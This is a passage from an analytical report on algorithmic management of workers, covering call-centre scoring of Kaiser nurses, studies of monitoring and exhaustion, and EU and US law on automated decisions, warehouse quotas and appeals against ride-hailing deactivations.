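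### How much can seven nurses prove?

The nurse who held back is the best witness to what she wanted to say and why she didn't say it. A call log wouldn't show this, because a nurse who has nothing more to say looks the same in it as one who is afraid to speak. If she is telling the truth, her account is enough to show that this kind of harm can happen. She had little to gain by inventing a story in which she failed a patient.

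Seven nurses' accounts can't establish how often this happens. The seven are fewer than 1% of the nurses now in Kaiser's call centres, and some of them help run a union that was about to bargain over AI. People who are content with their scores rarely contact reporters. Several nurses described the same 15-minute limit, which makes it more believable, though colleagues who attend the same meetings may also pick up the same beliefs about what managers want.

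Sanchez's remark about dismissals deserves extra weight because it doesn't help her side. It suggests that firing nurses for long calls is rare or unknown where she works. She could have missed cases elsewhere, and she fears that the pressure makes some nurses retire early, which a count of dismissals wouldn't include.

Testimony is even weaker evidence of what happened to patients. The nurses say they can't know, because their contact ends when the call does. In 2024 the news organisation CalMatters asked a state regulator for patients' complaints about the length of Kaiser's calls, and the regulator had none. The lack of complaints is evidence against many calls having been obviously rushed, but it is little evidence of whether nurses withheld comfort, because the woman with cancer could hardly complain about kind words she didn't know the nurse had held back.

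### Does monitoring exhaust people?

The Markup describes a 2023 survey by Virginia Doellgast and Sean O'Brady, who study call-centre work. The survey covered four developed countries and found that workers whose employers used AI to manage or monitor them had less time between calls and were more likely to feel emotionally drained. Nearly half of the respondents said AI tools made their jobs more stressful. An earlier study by the same researchers also linked performance monitoring to emotional exhaustion.

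A correlation like this could arise even if the software did no harm. Suppose a company has 100 agents on a complaints desk, where 60% feel drained, and 100 on a bookings desk, where 20% do. It monitors 80 of the complaints agents and 20 of the bookings agents, and the monitoring has no effect on anyone.

| | Monitored agents who feel drained | Unmonitored agents who feel drained |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints desk | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
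| Bookings desk | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both desks | 52 of 100 (52%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |

Overall, monitored agents look almost twice as likely to feel drained, but only because the company monitors the harder desk more. The difference disappears when researchers compare agents on the same desk. They can make similar comparisons within occupations in a large survey such as Eurofound's. But a survey that questions each person once can't show whether the monitoring or the strain came first. Exhausted workers may also notice or resent monitoring more. Following the same agents before and after their employer turns the scoring on, and comparing them with agents at sites where it starts later, would give a much better answer.

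Still, the correlation is useful evidence. It fits what agents say, and it would be surprising if the software generally made the work easier. It also suggests a more ordinary cause of strain than being watched, which is having less time to recover between calls. Kaiser's nurses used to get around ten minutes after a call to finish their notes and collect themselves. They now typically get 30 seconds or less when the lines are busy, though a manager may allow more after a very hard call. An employer could change the break and the scoring separately. If lost recovery time causes most of the exhaustion, only restoring the longer break would help much.

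### Did anyone wrong the nurse?

Nobody told the nurse to end her call with the dying woman or punished her for it. A republican would say that unchecked power often works this way, because people who fear a penalty restrain themselves. A lack of dismissals wouldn't show that Kaiser lacks this power, since it could presumably issue reprimands, which are also penalties.

But a republican has to show that the nurses lack control over that power, and the facts are mixed. The nurses have a contract, and stewards attend their performance meetings. The test of the empathy software ended after they petitioned against it, but Kaiser hasn't explained why, and union representatives heard that managers may bring the software back. If managers can do so without the union's agreement, the nurses have influence but not control. A contract term that barred Kaiser from using call length in any assessment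 would answer much of the republican objection, and it should require little change from the company if its denial is accurate.

For a relational egalitarian, that term might not be enough. The nurse had the training and had heard the woman's voice, yet she deferred to a script written by people who lacked her training and hadn't heard the call. She also said she used to joke with patients to help them heal, but stopped because she knows the calls are recorded. Under this kind of scoring, an experienced nurse is treated as someone who needs an excuse for every departure from the script.

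This objection can go too far, because surgeons follow checklists without anyone thinking less of them, and the checklists make patients safer. A script becomes a problem when a nurse can't depart from it for a good reason and have someone competent accept that reason. Vue describes nurses losing marks for overriding the software, which is more troubling than the script itself. Marking their judgment as an error without asking whether it was right puts them below whoever wrote the recommendation.

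The strongest argument for the scoring is that other patients are waiting. If the nurse had talked for ten more minutes on a busy day, someone with chest pain might have waited ten minutes longer. She couldn't see the queue from inside the call, and somebody has to consider it. That would be a good reason to watch average call length, but it doesn't justify setting the limit at 15 minutes or counting calls with an interpreter, which nurses say often take 30 minutes, in the same way. The length of the queue also depends on how many nurses Kaiser employs, so the union's demands on staffing and on AI belong together.

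Defenders could add that the nurses are free to leave and mostly don't. In September, Kaiser Permanente (2026) said that 95% of the union's nurses in Northern California stay from year to year, and that a typical staff nurse there earns over $100 an hour, about 7% above the market. Many may well stay because these are good jobs. But by Taylor's own reasoning, the freedom to leave protects workers only if they lose little by leaving. A nurse working 1,800 hours a year at $100 an hour would lose nearly $12,000 a year by giving up that 7% premium, so Kaiser could make the job somewhat worse before she gained by moving.

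They might also say that the nurse was mistaken, because Kaiser doesn't assess anyone by call length and would never have reprimanded her for kindness. If so, Kaiser let a false belief about its scoring spread among its nurses, and patients were worse off as a result. Kaiser could correct the belief by publishing the scorecard.

On the evidence so far, scoring can distort a worker's judgment even when nobody imposes a penalty. It is less clear whether it would do so if no penalty were possible, because the nurse expected one. The Co-op worker's distrust suggests that constant monitoring bothers people in itself, but that is one person's account of a new system. An employer could test whether the threat of a penalty matters by showing half of its agents their scores privately, with a binding promise that managers would never see them, while managers kept seeing the other half's scores. If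 the agents with private scores spent longer with distressed callers, fear of managers had been stopping them from doing so. If both groups kept equally close to the script, the scoring itself might be changing how they work, or following the script might have become a habit. Comparing them with agents whose calls nobody scores would help to tell which.

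## What courts and legislators have done

No court will hear a complaint that an employer has too much unchecked power. A nurse who shortens her calls for fear of a low score, or a driver who can't find out how an app sets her pay, has to name a wrong the law recognises, such as a decision no human made, a quota that leaves no time for the toilet, or a contract that wrongly calls her self-employed. Some of the laws against these wrongs reduce the employer's power a little, while others deal only with one of its effects.

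### Decisions that no human makes

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main data protection law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Suppose Petra's average rating falls to 4.6 overnight and the app automatically closes her account. Article 22 applies because no human took part in the decision and it takes away her livelihood.

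Despite this right, a company may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on the contract or on consent, she can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Another article entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved. Britain kept these rules when it left the EU, but loosened them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most automated decisions with similar safeguards.

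Drivers have tested these rights mainly in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European base. In March 2021 the district court there ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed were less successful, because the court accepted that Uber's staff had taken part in the decisions.

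The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view in April 2023. In three rulings on one day, it found that Uber and Ola used automated decisions to assign rides, calculate prices, rate drivers, score them for likely fraud and close accounts over suspected fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the case on account closures, in which Uber had told drivers it was deactivating them for fraud. Uber replied that humans had reviewed the cases, but the court found these reviews only symbolic, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. The court also held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information that a driver needs to understand a decision. Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. It later incurred €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

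The finding about symbolic review matters beyond ride-hailing, because many employers say that people make the decisions. A reviewer who confirms 120 flagged accounts in an eight-hour day spends four minutes on each. That may be enough when a driver has plainly lent her account to someone else, but it is hardly enough to hear her explanation. To judge whether the review is real, a court can ask what the reviewer saw, whether she could overrule the software, and how often she did.

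The Dutch data protection authority has since applied Article 22 on a much larger scale. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings, without any human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority. The findings cover 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, so they don't show how Uber closes accounts today. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews. It plans to appeal, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

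To obey Article 22, a platform could have an employee review Petra's account in the morning. If the employee can reopen the account, Petra benefits because she might persuade them to do so. But the company still chose 4.7 as the minimum rating. An employee who listens to her, finds no error and decides that 4.6 is too low can lawfully close the account. Article 22 prevents the company from dismissing her without human review, but still lets it decide which drivers are good enough.

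### When is a score a decision?

In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, which had supplied a poor score to a lender that then refused someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. A company might similarly argue that its software only produces scores.

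The court wanted to close a gap that could leave people without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency could refuse to explain a decision it said it hadn't made. The same gap can arise between a warehouse and its software vendor. A team leader who issues a warning for nearly every alert may also be drawing strongly on the software, though the high rate isn't proof, since the alerts could be right. The ruling concerned two separate companies, and courts still have to work out how far it applies within a single firm where one department scores workers and another disciplines them.

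A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned how much a company has to explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used. A company can't meet this requirement by handing over a complicated formula, though it may be able to do so by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. If the company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

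Such an explanation could help Amira, the picker who got a warning after an update that nobody noticed, by showing that 96 items an hour would have been enough and that the formula had changed. But she would first have to persuade a court that a written warning affects her significantly and that the team leader had only passed it on. Even if she succeeded, the right to know why the target is 96 wouldn't entitle her to have it changed.

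### Recording too much

Data protection law also limits how much an employer may record, whoever makes the decisions. In December 2023, CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) objected to three measures taken from workers' scanners:

- "Stow Machine Gun" flagged a worker who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, because hurried scanning leads to errors.
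- "Idle time" recorded gaps of ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" recorded gaps of between one and ten minutes.

CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanners to run its warehouses. It objected that workers might have to justify every pause, however short, and that the company kept detailed figures on every worker for 31 days. It thought weekly totals would have been enough to judge who needed training. CNIL also held against Amazon the fact that the pressure on workers contributed directly to the company's profits.

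The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned much of this in December 2025 and cut the fine to €15 million. It found that all three measures served legitimate interests without intruding excessively on workers' privacy, health or safety, according to ACA-Europe's digest of national rulings, *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports the court's reasoning that the first measure doesn't require anyone to work at a particular speed, that ten minutes is a substantial gap, and that the latency measure covers only the time around scheduled breaks. But the court agreed with CNIL that Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep every figure for 31 days.

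CNIL's worry about workers having to justify every pause is close to the republican complaint. In response, the Conseil d'État assessed whether the measures were excessive for their purpose, which is a different question from whether workers have any control over them. Its ruling on storage limits the company's power in one way, because a manager who wants to get rid of a picker has fewer old lapses to search for a pretext. But the company can still choose what counts as idle, provided the choice isn't excessive.

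### Treating every absence alike

Software can violate equality law even if it treats everyone the same. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's shift-booking system, which gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work. Simet and Bacciarelli report that it did so even when couriers had been ill or on strike.

Deliveroo's system ranked couriers by their absences regardless of the reasons, and a court held that this was unlawful. The ruling is a good example of a legal wrong without malice, because nobody at Deliveroo needed to dislike strikers for the system to count strikes against them. But the ruling is narrow. A platform could stop counting illness and strikes and still rank couriers by every other absence, under rules that it alone writes.

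### The claim over Uber's pay

The collective claim that drivers launched against Uber in September 2026 is more ambitious because it challenges how the company sets pay. Worker Info Exchange International, a foundation set up to bring such cases, filed it at the Amsterdam District Court for drivers in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania. The foundation says affected British drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021 (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). According to the Irish Examiner, the claim could cover about 241,000 drivers, and the foundation wants both damages and an order to stop Uber setting pay this way.

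The two main allegations in a GDPR lawsuit against Uber are that it subjects drivers to solely automated decisions, including profiling, and that it unlawfully used their past data to train the pay algorithm (MLex, *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers*, 2026). Uber categorically rejects both.

The case is at an early stage. Dutch law gives other organisations three months to file competing claims, after which the court decides whether the claim is admissible. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the drivers' claims must be similar enough for a court to decide them together, and a claim that requires the court to weigh individual circumstances is unsuitable. Uber could point out that some drivers in the Oxford study earned more after dynamic pricing began. The foundation could answer that the alleged breach was the same for every driver, even if their losses differed.

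Damages may be harder to win than a finding that Uber broke the law. Denmark's supreme court, in a case summarised by ACA-Europe, restated that compensation under the GDPR requires a breach, actual damage and a causal link between them. The claimants may struggle to prove that link, since even the Oxford researchers couldn't isolate the effect of the new pricing.

If the challenge succeeded, Uber might go back to a fixed rate per mile and minute, or it might ask drivers to consent to automated pricing. Drivers who need the work would probably agree. Either way, Uber could still lower the rate unless drivers also gained a say over it.

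### Platforms as employers

The Platform Work Directive, which EU governments approved in October 2024, goes beyond data protection by presuming that people are employees if a platform controls their work. This presumption addresses the wrong of controlling people's work while denying them employees' protections. The European Commission estimates that platforms misclassify about one in five of their workers as self-employed. No government voted against the directive and only Germany abstained, according to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026).

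Other parts of the directive deal with the software, and most of them also protect people who really are self-employed.

| Duty on the platform | What a courier gains | What the platform can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Treat her as an employee if it controls her work, unless it can prove otherwise | A minimum wage and paid leave | Set her tasks and pace, as any employer may |
| Explain its automated monitoring and decision systems | She learns what affects her jobs and pay | Keep the same rules |
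| Not process data on her emotional or psychological state | No mood scores | Score her speed and ratings |
| Have a human decide on suspending or closing her account | Someone must consider her case | Close it for breaking the platform's own rules |
| Give reasons and review significant decisions on request | She can have errors corrected | Uphold the decision |
| Inform and consult workers' representatives about its systems | A hearing before major changes | Go ahead if they disagree |

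The directive also forbids platforms to use these systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This ban comes closest to limiting what a platform may demand, though courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue. The duties to consult and explain give workers influence and information, but not a veto.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic met parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Unions fear that some governments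 will use the new laws to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

The delay matters because a directive binds governments, not private companies. A courier in Berlin generally can't use it to sue a platform until Germany passes a law implementing it. The Court of Justice can fine governments that are late. It fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a directive on whistleblowers, but such fines go to the EU's budget, not to couriers.

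Even a law passed on time can fail to reach the company that controls the work. Many German food couriers work for subcontractors, so a subcontractor may be their formal employer while the platform's app directs their work. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, argue that banning subcontracted labour in this way would help. The platform that directs the couriers would then at least be their formal employer too.

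Spain's Riders' Law has presumed since 2021 that food couriers are employees, but enforcement was weak at first. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers* reports that one company changed how its app operated, but the changes did little to make couriers more independent. The company went a year without penalty, even though unions, labour inspectors and middle managers knew about it. The authorities have since become tougher, and are now seeking about €450 million in unpaid contributions and fines from the delivery company Glovo.

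### Reading emotions and other risky uses of AI

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Few other rules forbid a kind of workplace software outright. The ban would appeal to a relational egalitarian, because a worker whose employer grades her feelings is in a humiliating position even if the grades are accurate.

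However, the ban has large gaps in call centres. It covers only systems that use biometric data, such as the sound of a voice, so it doesn't apply to software that infers an agent's mood from a transcript. It also doesn't apply to software that detects a raised voice without concluding that the agent is angry.

The ban also protects only workers. The Commission's guidelines accept that a call centre may track its customers' emotions by voice. An employer could give agents a bonus for ending calls with contented customers, which would put much the same pressure on an agent as a score for her own tone. And the ban doesn't normally apply to a British call centre like Nadia's, because Britain is outside the EU.

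The AI Act treats other management software as high-risk instead of banning it, including AI that decides on promotion or dismissal, monitors and evaluates workers, or allocates tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. Developers will have to manage risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee it, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

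The Act's requirements will improve how employers use software that assigns, ranks and monitors tasks, but they won't give workers any control over the software's goals. They also won't cover simple rules that managers write themselves, which generally don't count as AI under the Act.

The Platform Work Directive does not cover pickers and call-centre agents, but in December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers. The Commission planned a Quality Jobs Act for the end of 2026 and has consulted unions and employers on including algorithmic management in it. No proposal would be binding until the Parliament and national governments agree on a text, which took nearly three years for platform work.

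### Quotas and dismissal in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the GDPR, but several states have directly regulated the pace of warehouse work. California's law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of every quota she must meet and of what may happen if she misses it. Employers may not punish her for missing a quota they haven't disclosed, or one that prevents her from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety law. If she believes a quota has prevented her from doing any of these things, she can request the last 90 days of her own speed data.

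New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. Minnesota's also requires the state to investigate any warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30% above the industry average, whether or not anyone complains.

These laws prohibit secret quotas and quotas that leave no time for basic needs. The second prohibition does limit what an employer may demand, but only weakly. A picker who gets her breaks and has time to use the toilet may still have to work at a speed that leaves her exhausted every evening.

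California fined Amazon nearly $6 million under the law, counting about 59,000 violations at two warehouses at $100 each. Amazon appealed, arguing that it has no fixed quotas because it compares workers with their colleagues. If the courts accepted that argument, employers could avoid the law by using relative targets, which are the hardest for workers to predict. The state's view fits the law's purpose better, since a picker fired for being in the slowest 5% has missed an unwritten standard.

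Californian legislators have also tried to regulate dismissal by software. SB 7, a bill by the state senator Jerry McNerney, would have required employers to tell workers before using automated systems to make decisions about them, and barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that firms would have to notify workers about even harmless tools. McNerney introduced another bill on the subject, SB 947, in 2026.

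A rule of this kind would do less in California than in Europe, because American workers have so little protection against dismissal. After reviewing a case, a manager can still dismiss a picker for being slow, or without giving a reason. Requiring a human decision protects workers much better where the manager needs a good reason to dismiss them.

### A promise of consultation in Britain

In its *Plan to Make Work Pay*, the British government promised that proposals to introduce surveillance technology in workplaces would be subject to consultation and negotiation with unions or elected representatives, "with a view to agreement". In 2026 the government consulted the public on workplace monitoring.

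The TUC, a union federation, welcomes the consultation in its September 2026 response, *Make Work Pay*, and says that employers often introduce monitoring without negotiating. It cites a 2020 survey of 7,500 members of the union Prospect, in which more than 70% had no confidence in how their employers involved them in decisions about technology. Union members who answer a union's survey may be more critical than other workers, and the figure predates much of today's software.

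The republican complaint is much closer to being left out of a decision than to not having it explained. But an employer can negotiate with a view to agreement, fail to reach one, and install the software anyway. Whether a British law would restrain employers depends on what happens after talks fail, and so far there is only a consultation.

### Cost, secrecy and flexibility

The strength of employers' objections to these laws depends on what each law requires. Cost is a weak objection to human review of account closures. Suppose a platform with 100,000 drivers closes 2% of accounts in six months. If a proper review takes an hour and costs £30, all 2,000 reviews cost £60,000, or 60p per driver. Human review of every pay offer would be impractical. If each driver receives 20 offers a day, spending one minute on each offer would take more than 33,000 hours for a single day's offers. A law on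 automated pay therefore has to regulate the formula rather than individual offers.

Uber's argument about trade secrets failed in Amsterdam. Under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a judge can see the information without a competitor seeing it, which is a sensible way to handle such arguments. Companies have a better case for concealing how they detect fraud, because a driver who knows exactly which patterns trigger a check can avoid them. That justifies keeping some details of the checks secret, but not the reason for closing a particular driver's account, and it has little bearing on how a company calculates pay.

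Platforms also warn that these laws could reduce workers' flexibility. When the directive was agreed, the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that Uber called for national laws that protect platform workers while "maintaining the independence they prefer". This is a serious objection to the presumption of employment, because a platform that has to pay a minimum wage for waiting time has a reason to limit how many drivers can log in at once. A driver can still choose her hours if the platform has to explain its decisions and have a human close accounts, so the objection doesn't apply to those rules. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, expect both the presumption and the rules on automated systems to be difficult in some countries. They work for Littler, a law firm that represents employers, and their point about uncertainty is fair, because a company that operates in 27 countries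 may face 27 versions of the directive, most of which have yet to be written.

### A target that no law forbids

A hypothetical Irish warehouse in 2028 obeys every rule now on the EU's books. A manager with the authority to cancel warnings reviews each one properly. The company told its workers about the software before switching it on. It explains how it calculates the hourly target, keeps detailed scan records only briefly, doesn't score anyone's emotions and excuses absences for illness. One Monday it raises the target from 90 items an hour to 110.

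Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act forbids this. The Platform Work Directive doesn't apply to the warehouse, and a quota law like California's would only require the company to disclose the new quota and leave time for breaks. A picker who lost her job for managing 100 could claim unfair dismissal. A tribunal would probably ask whether the company had warned her, given her time to improve and treated her consistently, but it would be much less likely to decide that 100 should have been enough.

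Safety law offers the firmest limit. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to adapt work to the individual, partly to reduce the health effects of "work at a predetermined work-rate". If the company's own research showed that pickers' backs were at serious risk above 120 items an hour, a target of 130 would be hard to defend. But suppose the pickers would willingly agree only to 95. Safety law may keep the target below 120, but the company can choose any number between 95 and 120 unless the pickers have a union or works council strong enough to stop it.

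## Is a right to contest enough?

Suppose the pickers in that Irish warehouse win a right to challenge the new target of 110 items an hour. The company would then have to explain the target, hear their objections and send any dispute to an outsider. How much this reduces the company's power over them depends on how well the procedure works and what it lets them challenge.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit argued that a government can make decisions people never consented to without dominating them, as long as they can effectively challenge decisions that ignore their interests. Watkins explains in *Republicanism at Work* that Pettit's later theory gives citizens two roles. As authors, they have an equal say in making the laws, and as editors, they challenge laws that fail to serve them. If a warehouse only hears appeals, its pickers can act as editors but have no say in making the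 rules, which managers write.

Hsieh would leave the final decision with managers, but thinks a right to contest decisions is roughly what workers need, at least when a decision interferes with them severely. Breen and Hirvonen report two objections. Managers may have to listen to workers without having to act on what they hear, and in a serious conflict they will be tempted not to act. A right to contest also tends to cover only decisions already made, so workers can object to a policy but can't set the agenda. A binding outside panel would answer the first objection but not the second. The pickers could ask the panel to reject the target of 110, but they couldn't make the company discuss a target based on what a human back can stand.

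### Building software that people can challenge

Almada (2019), in *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making*, argued that designers should work from the start to build in a way to challenge an automated system. A human reviewer can do little if, for example, the software kept no record of the data it used.

The law professors Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, proposed an individual right modelled on due process, the legal principle that people should get a fair hearing before they lose something important. They distinguish rights that only guarantee a procedure from rights that also set a standard the decision must meet. Petra's right to a human review of her closed account is procedural, so it doesn't affect the company's minimum rating of 4.7. Under a standard such as "just cause", she could argue that 4.7 is an unreasonable minimum.

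In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink and colleagues (2022) drew together features that make a system easier to challenge throughout its life, such as explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. More recent work has produced tools for people who bring challenges, including a union in Washington state.

### What an effective appeal needs

| An appeal needs | What can happen without it |
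|---|---|
| Notice before the penalty | The worker finds out when she can't log in |
| Reasons she can answer | She has to guess which trip or scan caused the problem |
| Access to the data | She can't show that her scanner was offline |
| A reviewer able to reverse the decision | Someone sympathetic listens and changes nothing |
| Suspension of the penalty meanwhile | She wins after her savings have run out |
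| Protection from retaliation | She keeps quiet, or wins and gets worse shifts |
| Correction of the rule as well as the case | Her colleagues keep getting the same wrong flag |

The reviewer also needs time and must be willing to disagree with the software. The Amsterdam court, for example, found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic. British call-centre agents seemed less negative about the scoring where they could challenge a score more easily.

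Suspending the penalty until a panel meets is the hardest requirement to apply to every case. A platform can't let a driver accused of assault keep carrying passengers in the meantime, but it could hear such cases first and compensate the driver for lost earnings if the accusation turns out to be false.

Retaliation is hard to prove when software assigns the work, because a driver who gets fewer offers after an appeal can't tell whether the cause is retaliation or lower demand. Correcting a rule requires someone who can change it and accepts responsibility for it. In the OECD's survey, the most common worry among managers who used these tools was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong.

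Even a good procedure usually depends on the worker to start it. Watkins quotes Pettit's warning that when the weaker party must trigger a protection, doing so "can have costs of its own". Pettit therefore wants active monitoring of the stronger party as well.

### Seventy-nine mistakes that nobody corrects

Suppose a warehouse's software flags 1,000 cases of idle time in a month, and 100 of the flags are wrong. Thirty of the 100 wrongly flagged workers appeal, and 21 win. The other 79 wrong flags stand, 9 because the appeal failed and 70 because nobody appealed, even though a 70% success rate for appeals sounds fair.

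Perfect reviewers would correct only 9 more wrong flags. If twice as many of the wrongly flagged workers appealed and the same share won, reviewers would correct 21 more. So the company could do more good by making appeals easy and safe than by improving its reviewers. It also shouldn't measure the software's error rate by counting only successful appeals, because that would give 2.1% when the true rate is 10%.

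Correcting the rule could do more than either. Suppose 60 of the wrong flags came from one aisle with a poor wireless signal, and 14 of the 21 successful appeals concerned that aisle. A manager who noticed the pattern could cancel the other 46 wrong flags from the aisle without waiting for more appeals. That would leave 33 wrong flags instead of 79, and fixing the signal would prevent the same mistakes next month.

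### What happened in Seattle

Seattle tested a right of appeal for ride-hailing drivers on a large scale. Under an ordinance that took effect in July 2021, drivers who lost their accounts could take their cases to a resolution centre run by the Drivers Union, a Teamsters affiliate. In *Deactivation with and without Representation*, Schwartz, Weber and Brown (2023) reviewed 1,420 of the centre's cases up to January 2023, surveyed 134 drivers and held focus groups with 16.

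About 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, Yoon-Hendricks reported in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (2023). The median suspension among drivers who returned was 111 days. Seattle's rules allowed compensation of $200 a day where a company didn't supply or accept a driver's earnings records. At that rate, a driver suspended for 111 days would have to do without $22,200 until the case ended.

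Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for nearly ten years when he lost his account in September 2022. He said two drunk passengers had attacked him after one was sick in his car. The police found he wasn't at fault, but he got an answer from Uber only the following March, with the centre's help, and the company didn't restore his account until August. He kept driving for Lyft, but got so few trips that he compared it to working part-time.

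The 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five deactivations were wrong. The union may have turned away hopeless cases, and drivers who expected to lose may not have asked for its help. More than half the cases concerned "minor" matters, such as an expired licence or a scanned document where the company wanted the original. A driver who uploads a new licence gets her account back without anyone having made a mistake. Lyft fairly objected that the study ignored the other ways drivers could ask for a review, so the cases may not be representative.

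Schwartz and colleagues also found that drivers of colour lost their accounts at about the same rate as white drivers but got them back more often. They take this to mean that drivers of colour lost accounts more often over problems that could be resolved. The focus groups also provided some evidence that drivers who feared losing their accounts reported fewer of the unsafe conditions they met.

The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report*, which covers the centre's first six months, helps to explain the delays. The union represented 479 drivers and won back 140 accounts by the end of the year, so many of the others were presumably still waiting. The companies often cited only a "violation of community guidelines", without dates or details, and the union had to press them for more. Background checks and customer complaints each accounted for 27.4% of the cases, and star ratings for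 only 5.6%. Most of these disputes seem to have been about what had happened, such as whether a crash was the driver's fault. Appeals suit such disputes because the driver doesn't need to challenge the company's rule.

The report also describes a married couple from Gambia who bought a new car for $50,000 to drive in shifts. The company rejected their account for "fraudulent documents". A mechanic had written 2021 instead of 2022 on the inspection form. He corrected it, and the couple explained the error through the company's internal appeal, but the company replied that its decision was final. This could have happened without anyone at the company wishing them harm. The couple still had debts to pay and no one else there to ask.

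### Stronger rights, with gaps

Since 2023, a Washington state law has sent disputes over deactivated driver accounts to a panel that includes a neutral person both sides agree on. The panel can order a company to restore an account and repay lost earnings. The Drivers Union backed the law, and so did Uber and Lyft, which suggests that platforms can tolerate binding outside review.

Uber's agreement under this law allows 30 days for an informal settlement, after which the company has to show just cause. But according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*, drivers can't appeal a deactivation for fraud, assault or several other kinds of serious misconduct. If an accusation is enough to trigger that exclusion, the Gambian couple would have had no appeal, even though a neutral person could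 have settled their case in minutes.

Seattle's second ordinance for delivery apps took effect in January 2025. Companies must give workers their deactivation policies, the records behind a decision and a way to challenge it. They must also give 14 days' notice unless they allege egregious misconduct. Until June 2027, the city can enforce only the procedure and can't investigate whether a company had a permissible reason, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. Workers can themselves sue over the reason, but someone who has just lost her income may struggle to pay a lawyer. After June 2027, the city can also require a fair investigation and proportionate penalties.

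In the ordinance's first 14 months, 249 workers asked the city about the law. City staff helped more than 30 of them get reactivated and made companies repeat the process in over 20 cases, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026). The numbers are small, but without the total number of deactivations, we can't tell whether few workers needed help or few asked for it. Companies must now send the city quarterly figures on deactivations, challenges and reinstatements, which could show which is true.

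Figures on appeal outcomes are badly needed, as two widely different claims from New York show. *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) covers both. A civil rights group analysed surveys of nearly 350 deactivated drivers and found that over 90% stayed locked out, although nearly all had tried to appeal. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, says it won back more than 4,000 accounts in 2024, or 90% of the cases it opened.

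The survey's figures and the guild's could both be accurate. Drivers who have their accounts back have little reason to fill in a survey for deactivated drivers, and the guild counts only cases it took on. The guild's total probably also includes many short suspensions. New York has almost 100,000 app drivers, so if Uber permanently removes fewer than 2% of its drivers every six months, as it says, it removes at most about 4,000 a year there. The guild would have had to reverse nearly all of those removals to reach its total without counting suspensions. Uber told Work-Bites that it couldn't confirm the guild's figure.

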